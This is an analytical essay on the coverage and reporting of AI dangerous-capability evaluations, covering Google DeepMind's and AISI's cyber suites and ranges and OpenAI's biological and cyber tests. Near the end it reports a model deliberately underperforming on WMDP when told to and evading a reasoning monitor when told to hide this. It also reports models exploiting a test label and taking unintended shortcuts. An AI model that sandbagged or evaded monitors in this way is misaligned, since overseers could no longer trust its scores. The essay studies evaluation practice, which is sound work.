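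| Installation | Gains a lasting foothold | 3% | 3 | Exploiting remote services |
| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 6% | 4 | Protocol tunnelling |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | 18% | 4 | Automated exfiltration (copying data out) |
| All stages | | 100% | 32 | |

Every stage has at least three techniques, so no stage is obviously missing. But the distribution of techniques is a little surprising for a suite meant to follow the bottlenecks. Exploitation has a quarter of the techniques but accounts for only a tenth of the cost of an attack, while weaponization has half as many techniques as exploitation and more than three times the cost. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, an attacker would save about 18% of the total, compared with about 5% for exploitation.

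This doesn't prove that the suite covers weaponization poorly, because the table lists techniques, not challenges. One challenge might involve six techniques, or ten challenges might all involve the same one. The entries also range in breadth from a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a single piece of software, to "web exploration", and content injection appears under two stages. The number of challenges at each stage would be much better evidence, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not include it with the list.

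### Four levels of difficulty

Google DeepMind published the number of challenges at each difficulty level. It tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

| Level | Definition | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Straightforward, to check that the model can follow basic instructions | 2 | 2 |
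| Easy | Exploits a common vulnerability in a new context; practitioners with limited experience can solve it | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | Takes several steps, such as combining exploits | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | Needs several different insights and a non-trivial implementation; challenging even for experienced practitioners | 12 | 1 |
| All levels | | 50 | 11 |

Experts set the difficulty levels using their own judgment and comparisons with public challenges, whereas the UK AI Security Institute bases its levels on how long people take to solve each challenge. Outsiders still learn more from the experts' definitions than they would from a ranking within a secret test, because the definitions refer to the skill an attacker would need. Outsiders can also see from the levels that only two of the 50 challenges are trivial and more than half are medium.

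The model could run up to 30 commands in each attempt and made an average of about 25 attempts per challenge. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It often made small mistakes in command syntax or got stuck trying minor variations of the same approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one.

The introduction to their paper gives a slightly different result, with 12 challenges solved, including six easy ones and no hard ones. The researchers ran the model with two sets of supporting software, their own and the vendor's, which might explain the difference. The results by skill suggest that 11 is the right total to use with them.

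### Working out the size of each skill group

Rodriguez and colleagues also sorted the results into four skill groups. In the text they give a success rate for each group but not the number of challenges in it. As with the bacterial pilot, readers can work out the missing numbers from the percentages.

| Skill group | What it includes | Success rate | Solved (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Avoiding discovery, hiding who is responsible, adapting | 40% | 6 of 15 |
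| Vulnerability exploitation | Developing exploits, getting round protections | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |
| Malware development | Writing attack programs and malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering | Researching public sources, exploring networks | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| All groups | | 22% | 11 of 50 |

A rate of 6.25% is one in 16, so the number of vulnerability challenges must be a multiple of 16. By the same reasoning, the number must be a multiple of nine for information gathering, ten for malware and five for operational security. Those three groups therefore have at least 24 of the 50 challenges between them, which leaves at most 26 for the vulnerability group. It must have 16, and the other three must have 34 in total.

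The numbers of operational security and malware challenges are both multiples of five, so subtracting the number of information gathering challenges from 34 must also give a multiple of five. Of the possible numbers, only nine works. The remaining 25 challenges could be 15 on operational security and ten on malware, or five on operational security and 20 on malware. The first split gives 11 solved challenges and the second gives ten. Since the reported total is 11, the groups must have 15, 16, ten and nine challenges. No combination gives the 12 solved challenges reported in the introduction.

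This calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that the rates are the share of challenges solved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The chart's caption supports this by calling them "challenge solve rates", but the description of the scoring method refers to successful attempts.

The other assumption, that each challenge belongs to exactly one group, is less secure. Rodriguez and colleagues say that each challenge targets "at least one" bottleneck skill, and that simulated attacks on networks usually require several. If some challenges counted towards more than one group, the group sizes would add up to more than 50 and other answers would be possible. But the rates match both published totals so closely that the researchers probably gave each challenge a single group when they calculated the scores.

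### Two suites with the same totals

Outsiders know how many challenges test each skill and how many fall at each difficulty level, but not how the two overlap. For example, they know that 15 challenges concern operational security and 12 are hard, but not how many are both. A joint table would give the number of challenges for each of the 16 combinations of skill and difficulty.

Here are two invented suites that fit everything Rodriguez and colleagues published. The numbers in the last two columns are for strawman, easy, medium and hard challenges, in that order.

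| Skill group | Challenges | Spread-out suite | Concentrated suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 15 | 1, 2, 8, 4 | 1, 4, 10, 0 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 16 | 0, 3, 9, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 12 |
| Malware development | 10 | 0, 2, 6, 2 | 0, 3, 7, 0 |
| Information gathering | 9 | 1, 1, 5, 2 | 1, 1, 7, 0 |
| All groups | 50 | 2, 8, 28, 12 | 2, 8, 28, 12 |

The spread-out suite has at least two hard challenges in every group. The concentrated suite can't show whether a model could do difficult work in three of the four areas, because all 12 hard challenges are about exploiting vulnerabilities. Both suites are also consistent with the number of challenges Gemini 2.0 Flash solved in each group and at each difficulty level.

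The published totals don't guarantee that any particular cell of the 16 contains a challenge. Even the cell most likely to have one, medium challenges on vulnerability exploitation, could be empty, because all 28 medium challenges could be among the 34 challenges in the other three groups. It would be strange to build a suite that way, though.

The joint table would also help readers interpret the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the operational security challenges but only 6% of the vulnerability challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that hiding may depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. That explanation is plausible if the real suite is like the spread-out one, but if it is more like the concentrated one, the model may simply have faced easier challenges on operational security. The researchers then judged the model moderately effective at helping attackers stay undetected,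 and a defender acting on that judgment would need to know which explanation was right.

Publishing the joint table would require only nine more numbers, since the other seven can be calculated from the totals. It would not cause contamination, and it seems less of an information hazard than the list of techniques, which is already public.

A joint table of skill and difficulty might still have too few challenges in each cell to support a conclusion. An even split of the 12 hard challenges would give each skill only three.

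### Do any of the challenges test phishing or denial of service?

The researchers also sort the challenges into three types. Some require the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a limited target, such as one machine. Others test whether it can operate without setting off security software. The rest place it in a simulated network where it has to plan, explore and combine several skills.

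Of the seven attacks on the list, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and zero-day attacks fit easily into the first challenge type. Malware fits partly into the second, and the suite has a separate skill group for developing it. Man-in-the-middle attacks appear in the list of techniques. No challenge type obviously corresponds to phishing or denial of service.

The suite probably tests some parts of phishing. Rodriguez and colleagues identify phishing's bottlenecks as gathering information about the target, creating the malicious payload and transmitting it. The challenges on information gathering and malware could cover the first two. But none of the three types involves persuading a person to believe a message, and phishing isn't among the four techniques listed under delivery. Nothing in the published description suggests that any challenge includes a simulated employee who reads email,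 though one could.

The challenges cover denial of service even less. Its bottlenecks include generating enough traffic, getting past defences that filter it, keeping the attack going and hiding its source. The operational security challenges might test hiding the source. But all four techniques in the final stage are ways of copying data out of a network, whereas a denial-of-service attack succeeds by making something stop working.

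The format of the challenges may be partly responsible. Finding a hidden string of text represents stealing information more naturally than it represents taking a website offline or fooling an employee. An evaluator who used only this format could cover every stage of the attack chain and still leave out whole kinds of attack.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) later confirmed a gap of this kind. It introduced a new set of challenges that "expands the coverage" to all seven attacks, which implies that the original 50 covered fewer. The report did not name the missing attacks, but phishing and denial of service are the obvious candidates. A careful reader could have suspected the gap months before from the earlier description.

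### The claim of broad coverage

Rodriguez and colleagues believe their benchmark covers offensive cyber skills across the whole attack chain more comprehensively than any before it. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the framework in April and said that it covers every phase of the chain and addresses a wide range of threats.

The first part of that claim is reasonable for the benchmark if one technique is enough to cover a stage, but the benchmark may still not cover every stage of every attack. Seven attacks with seven stages make 49 combinations, so 50 challenges spread evenly would provide only about one for each. Some combinations would need no challenge, but others would need several at different levels of difficulty. The published bottleneck analysis is also incomplete because it omits cross-site scripting, one of the seven attacks.

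The researchers found that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and developing new exploits, and often neglect evasion, obfuscation (disguising malicious code or activity) and persistence (keeping access to a system). They thought AI could help attackers substantially in these neglected areas.

Google DeepMind's own suite seems to correct some of the imbalance. If the reconstruction is right, operational security has 15 challenges, almost as many as vulnerability exploitation. Persistence is harder to check because it has no skill group of its own and belongs mainly to the installation stage, which has the fewest techniques of the seven stages. The evidence that AI is especially useful for evasion is fairly weak, because it depends partly on six solved challenges that may have been easier than the rest.

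### How later reports score the suite

The Gemini 3 Pro report calls the 50 challenges the first version of Google's "key skills" benchmark. The four skill areas are now reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Vulnerability exploitation and malware development are no longer separate areas, and the report doesn't explain where those challenges went. Developing an exploit might now count as tool development and running one as tool usage, but that is a guess. The group sizes worked out above therefore can't be applied to the new areas.

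The report gives the number of hard challenges and shows scores by difficulty, but has no count or score for each skill area, which makes it less informative about coverage of skills than the original paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of companies' testing, describes the benchmark as eight challenges mapped to four skills. The eight may be a subset that Google used for an earlier model, but anyone relying on the review would think the benchmark was much smaller than it is.

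Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those with unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both in the intended way. This result took the model past an alert threshold, a sign that it may be approaching the capability threshold for cyber attacks.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts per challenge and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, compared with 10 to 30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 45% chance of solving a challenge in 30 attempts and a 78% chance in 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, including web search. The improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts.

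Only one hard challenge in the original suite remained unsolved, so the suite could no longer show that a model was safe. Google had also retired its other cyber tests because they added little. It therefore relied heavily on the new set of 13 harder challenges, which simulate complete attacks, to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the capability threshold. The model solved none of these challenges from start to finish.

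This is a better test of whether a model can link the stages, but 13 challenges are not many for seven kinds of attack. If each challenge represents one kind, at least one kind has only one challenge. Although the model failed all 13, its success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 21%. The score also doesn't show how far the model got. It might have failed at the first stage every time, or completed every stage but the last. Google said it hoped to publish more details of the new set later.

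The company's reports have since become longer. The cybersecurity part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on threat models, capability assessment, elicitation and independent testing. The report's "Coverage Evaluations" section is in the chapter on safeguards against misuse and doesn't describe what the capability tests cover.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. The headline figure was 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). That benchmark covers software vulnerabilities, which Rodriguez and colleagues thought were already getting most of the attention. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still had no entry for Carbon.

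## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: difficulty levels and multi-step attacks

Google DeepMind's original challenges became too easy for its best model in under a year, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had the same problem with its own challenges. AISI, a government body that tests leading models, also keeps its cyber tasks secret, but it published results throughout 2026. Some results come from short, separate challenges, and others come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

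### Ninety-six separate challenges

AISI's suite of separate challenges had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The tasks test skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. It gave the number of tasks at each level for a subset of 70 that lets it compare new models with older ones.

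| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |
| All levels | | 70 |

AISI listed the skills without giving the number of tasks for each, so readers could not tell whether all eight expert tasks were about attacking websites. They had the same problem with Google DeepMind's hard challenges.

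The subset probably makes the full suite look easier than it is. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level scores for four models, from a time when the suite had 95 tasks. AISI had given models five attempts at each of its harder tasks in April 2026. If it did the same here, the only number of expert tasks that fits all four percentages is 21, which makes 105 attempts. (The number can't be above 34, because the subset has eight expert tasks and leaves out 26 others.)

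| Model | Expert-level pass rate | Successful attempts (worked out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 of 105 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 of 105 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 of 105 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 of 105 |

Expert tasks would then make up 22% of the suite, compared with 11% of the subset. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by three attempts, so the two models are about equal. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, gave Mythos Preview a slightly higher score of 73%, or perhaps 77 attempts. A new set of runs or a change to the tasks could explain the difference.

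### Counting the steps of an attack

Separate challenges can't show whether a model could link its skills together, so AISI also built ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's chart of the results also marks nine milestones, according to the news site The Decoder.

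The steps form a sequence, so a model that reaches step 20 has normally completed the 19 before it. Readers can therefore learn from one number how far into an attack a model got. They also know where the attack begins and ends, though they haven't seen any of the techniques. Evaluators can count completed attacks instead of multiplying the success rates for separate stages.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's average is a little misleading because it mixes complete attacks with much shorter ones. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18.

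Steps are also an uneven measure of progress. The average step would take a person about 38 minutes, but one might take five minutes and another four hours. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps, which may have been much less than half of the work.

A more serious limitation is that a range tests later steps only if the model reaches them. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This result provides almost no evidence about the model's ability on the remaining 21 steps. AISI also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it could not keep working through a long plan.

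AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, had the same problem. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete the range, but added that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Someone who knew only the range's subject and the result might have concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, when it had never reached that part of the range.

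Evaluators can avoid this by starting some runs partway through the attack. The AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a similar approach on an earlier range with nine flags, or hidden strings, to find. The institute tested models on individual flags in isolation and gave each flag a difficulty level. It published results only for the first three, so readers could not see how models did on the later part of the attack.

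### Missing defenders and an accidental shortcut

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out how the attacker got in, for example by deceiving an employee or stealing a password. Readers who see a count of 32 steps need to know where the first step begins, because they may otherwise assume the count covers a whole attack.

AISI also said that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The number of steps does not measure how well a range is defended. If AISI had added a team of defenders, the attack might still have had 32 steps, but each could have been harder.

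AISI's newest range fills part of the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

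All 12 runs were on one network, with the same layout and weaknesses each time. They are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually break into that network, but weaker evidence about others. One run on each of 12 different networks would have covered much more.

Removing the planted route made the test more realistic, but it also made it harder to provide a numbered list of steps, because the designers did not decide the steps in advance. The headline results are the numbers of runs solved, so readers can't tell from them whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the start or came close to succeeding.

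*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations AISI reported. The range's machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. The goal was narrow, so the range did not test everything an attacker might do after gaining control. AISI measured what the models could do alone, not how much they could help a human attacker.

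One of the gaps came from a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI had intended to test that stage, so a coverage table based on the design would have listed it as covered. Outsiders know about the gap only because AISI found and reported the mistake. Other evaluators could help by describing which stages the models actually went through, as well as the stages they had planned to test.

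### Measuring difficulty in years, hours or dollars

AISI probably assigns its four difficulty levels by expert judgement, as Google DeepMind does, although AISI defines them by years of experience. Outsiders can check whether scores fall from each level to the next, as they should if the levels are right, and whether the definitions stay the same. In December 2025, AISI described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience, but in July 2026 it said they needed roughly one to three years. Readers can't tell whether AISI moved any tasks or only reworded the definition.

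AISI has a separate scale based on time. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

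Other researchers can time different people on different tasks and compare the trends. AISI estimated in February that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in a study involving ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The similar results support the overall trend, but they don't confirm the time AISI assigned to any particular secret task.

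Outsiders can check the time given for each task when the tasks are public. Cybench, a benchmark made from past hacking competitions, rates each task by how long the first team took to solve it. That is the fastest time of any team, so a typical expert would probably need longer.

Ranking AISI's tasks by years of experience gives a different order from ranking them by hours of work. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and on the sixth when AISI removed its usual limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Yet it failed 29% of its attempts at expert tasks, so most of those failures must have been on shorter tasks. An outsider who saw only one of these scales could easily misjudge which tasks were still hard for models.

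The token limit changes the measured difficulty on either scale. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The second estimate is less certain because AISI's longest task in May was 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the suite's longest task. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have found no model capable of the attack.

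Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which supplied Google DeepMind's challenges, has proposed measuring cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that this is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model makes five attempts at $10 each and succeeds once, the cost per success is $50. Outsiders can check the calculation if evaluators publish the costs and results, and they can compare the figure with the price of hiring a person.

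This measure is useful for judging whether an attack is affordable, but it depends on the model as well as the task. The cost may fall with the next model even though the task hasn't changed, and it is undefined if the model never succeeds. It also depends on the token limit. A low limit leads to few successes and a high cost for each, while a very high one wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

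In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular also reports results for its FrontierCyber suite in four bands of "predictive" difficulty. Each solved challenge is a successful attack on a current, widely used system. The software's makers could in principle confirm that the weakness was real, which gives outsiders a kind of check that an invented network doesn't allow.

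### When the hardest tasks stop being hard

Any of these measures can become outdated. Suppose three generations of models take AISI's 70-task subset. The task counts in this table are real, but the results are invented.

| Level | Tasks | Solved by model A | Solved by model B | Solved by model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Apprentice | 25 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
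| Practitioner | 19 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Expert | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Highest expert-level success rate compatible with the result | | 31% | 71% | 100% |

Model A fails all eight expert tasks, so by the formula used for the locked office, its true success rate on similar tasks is probably no higher than 31%, which is somewhat reassuring. Model B's three successes raise that upper limit to 71%, and model C's results set no upper limit. The first two columns are the same for all three models. If a developer published them with model C's report, readers would see the same sensible spread of difficulty as before, even though the suite is no longer informative for a model that capable.

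AISI's real results have followed the same pattern. Models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, and the best model solved 50% about two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. By May 2026, AISI could calculate time horizons for the newest models only by keeping the low token limit, because the models succeeded too often without it.

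Evaluators could list the best score so far, with its date, beside the number of tasks at each level. AISI's charts already show much of this. A reader who saw "eight expert tasks, best score 73%" would know not to treat the expert level as a barrier, and an attacker would learn nothing new about the tasks.

The suite is still useful for weaker models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as leading models released four months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed well below the leading models in preliminary tests.

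The ranges have become outdated even faster than the separate challenges. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

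Zero Energy can still distinguish models by speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the range can no longer provide evidence that a model at least as capable as these two cannot carry out an attack on such a network.

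## How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their suites in model reports

AISI tests models from many companies, but readers usually first learn what a new model can do from the developer's report. OpenAI gives the size of most of its tests but says little about the stages of an attack, although it used to name five for biology. Anthropic labelled its private cyber challenges by topic in 2025. In 2026 it began to rely less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk.

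### What became of OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss model card lists all five biological stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anyone who knows the stages can ask how many questions a suite has on each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mentions the stages of making a biological threat in its description of only one capability test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from laboratory work or from colleagues. OpenAI says the questions "span all 5 stages", but it doesn't name the stages or give a question count or score for any of them. That description would be true if each stage had 12 questions, or if one had 56 and the other four had one each.

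Refusals make the coverage even less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 of the 60 questions. OpenAI then counted every refusal or incomplete answer given for safety reasons as a success, which raised the score to 90%, or 54 questions. If each stage has about 12 questions, the 16 refused or incomplete answers could include every question in a stage. Counting them as successes is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it doesn't show what the model could have done on those questions. A count of these answers by stage would show whether the model avoided an entire stage.

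OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between new models, and is considering retiring it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists eight biological tests for a model aimed at life sciences research. None of them has this test's old name, though one called "Biorisk knowledge" may cover some of the same material.

OpenAI still divides attacks into stages when it checks its safeguards. It wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to develop a "weaponization lifecycle". It could probably sort its capability questions by stage too.

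### Laboratory skills and biological design

OpenAI rates biological capability against two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

Four tests inform the High rating. The last column counts refusals as successes.

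| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio's VCT) | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The thresholds come from human experts' scores, so readers get a reasonable idea of how hard each test is, but much less of how difficulty varies within it. The number of questions also slightly overstates their variety, since the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench come from 52 laboratory procedures, with three questions each.

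All four tests concentrate on laboratory work. OpenAI considers practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. That is a plausible threat model, and publishing it lets outsiders disagree. Someone who thinks novices would struggle more to obtain materials, for example, could point out that at most 60 of the 646 questions have any stated link to that stage. If OpenAI drops both of the tests it is considering retiring, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, the remaining 430 questions will have no stated link to any of the five stages.

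OpenAI bases the Critical rating on four other tests, which it groups under "novel design". The model must predict the results of laboratory experiments on altered virus shells used in gene therapy, mutations in a human protein, the entry of bat coronaviruses into cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four.

Item counts are a poor guide to coverage here. The virus-shell test requires predictions about 1,100 sequences, more than all the High questions combined, but they are all variants of one kind of shell. A model could be bad at this task and good at another design task more relevant to weapons. OpenAI is fairly open about such limits. It calls the tests proxies, says that the coronavirus experiment is less relevant to threats than the design problem it stands for, and admits that the thresholds were difficult to set. It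 also plans to cover "additional risk pathways", which implies that the current tests omit some, though OpenAI doesn't say which.

Readers can work out some of them from the discussion of safeguards in another chapter of the same card. There, OpenAI names five bottlenecks that a model would have to ease to reach the Critical threshold, and all four Critical tests fall under one of them.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes descriptions of several new exercises from the GPT-6.2 report, published in November. This table lists them alongside the September tests. OpenAI itself assigned the four design tests to a bottleneck, and the table places the other tests based on what they measure.

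| Bottleneck | OpenAI's tests in September | New exercises Turner describes |
|---|---|---|
| Creative ideation | Blank | EUREKA-Bench, expert red teaming |
| Novel design | Four Critical tests | Blank |
| Wet-lab assistance | Four High tests, aimed at novices | Blank |
| Operational assistance | Blank | Blank |
| Laboratory automation | Blank | Simulated laboratory workflow |

In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. In the laboratory exercise, run by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated facility, without help after the run started. A third new test, Bio-Probe, tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and doesn't fit neatly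 under any of the five bottlenecks.

Two blanks in the September column are therefore filled by November, but the new evidence is thin. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result in the laboratory exercise. For the red teaming, two experts in pandemic science gave brief, open-ended prompts to a version of the model without biological safeguards, to see whether it would come up with dangerous ideas on its own. They judged it weak at this. Readers know that the experts tested ideation, but not how many prompts they tried or how many kinds of threat they considered.

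OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate headings for tests for High capability, tests for Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". This is an improvement for outsiders, who can otherwise mistake an exploratory test for part of the case that a model is safe. STREAM recommends much the same practice.

OpenAI's descriptions of the tests it is retiring are also useful. One test asked a model to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without telling it that only one would. GPT-6 Astra scored zero. Picking one of the five at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how the model approached the question more than what it knew about biology. But OpenAI's stated reason for dropping the test was that some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. Readers could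 not have spotted either problem from the test's name and score.

### A chemical rating without chemical tests

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High for "biological and chemical" capability, but all ten tests in that part of the card, including the two it is retiring, are biological. The company says it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole category. This is the card's clearest statement of a gap in its testing. Li and colleagues' unlearning results suggest that biology scores are a poor guide to chemistry.

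OpenAI does report a score on WMDP, the public test with a chemical part, in the chapter on monitoring. GPT-6 Astra got 84.8% on 400 questions, with no separate figure for chemistry. OpenAI was testing whether the model could underperform on purpose. When told to, it lowered its score to 68.9%. When it was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning missed roughly nine in ten of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this covertly. Readers therefore need more than a complete table of tasks to interpret a low score, because the table can't show whether the model was trying.

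### OpenAI's cyber tests

OpenAI's model reports from early 2025 sorted hacking challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. These labels were easy to understand, but they described the competitions people enter at each level, not the difficulty of a real attack. By September 2026 the company had retired its internal capture-the-flag challenges because they were too easy for models, and replaced them with six automated tests.

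| Test | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | Exploit known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Not stated | The same with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 | Find flaws in V8 and in Firefox's equivalent |
| ExploitGym | 869 | Exploit known flaws in ordinary programs (502), V8 (181) and the Linux kernel (186) |
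| SRE-Bench | 262 | Reverse engineer programs without their source code |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Break out of or through software of the kind that contains AI agents |

The five tests with a stated size have 1,377 items in total, of which 405 (29%) concern the JavaScript engines of two browsers. The 262 items in SRE-Bench come from only 19 programs. OpenAI gives enough detail for readers to work out these figures, which most developers do not.

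None of the tests is labeled with a stage of an attack chain, but nearly all the items would fall under finding and exploiting weaknesses. OpenAI's experts also tested the model on a real browser and a real operating system, but these exercises fall under the same stages. The company's own tests don't obviously cover scouting a target, moving through a network or staying hidden, although Irregular's outside tests cover some of this.

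The gap matters less because a model can meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability in either of two ways. It can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. OpenAI needed evidence for only one of these, and its tests provide plenty for the first. To show that a model fell short of the threshold, a developer would need to test both.

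The missing stages matter more for safeguards. OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. The automated tests are directly relevant to the first scenario. They are much less informative about how far the model would get in the other two, where an attacker has a lot left to do after breaking in.

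Most of the newer tests have no difficulty levels. ExploitBench comes closest, with 16 milestones in five tiers that run from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of the program. GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, so the milestones no longer separate strong models. OpenAI warns that the model's memory of past flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered.

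Sandbox Bench has the most useful breakdown, which groups results by type of target. GPT-6 Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. The totals let readers see that three proxies are too few to support much of a conclusion.

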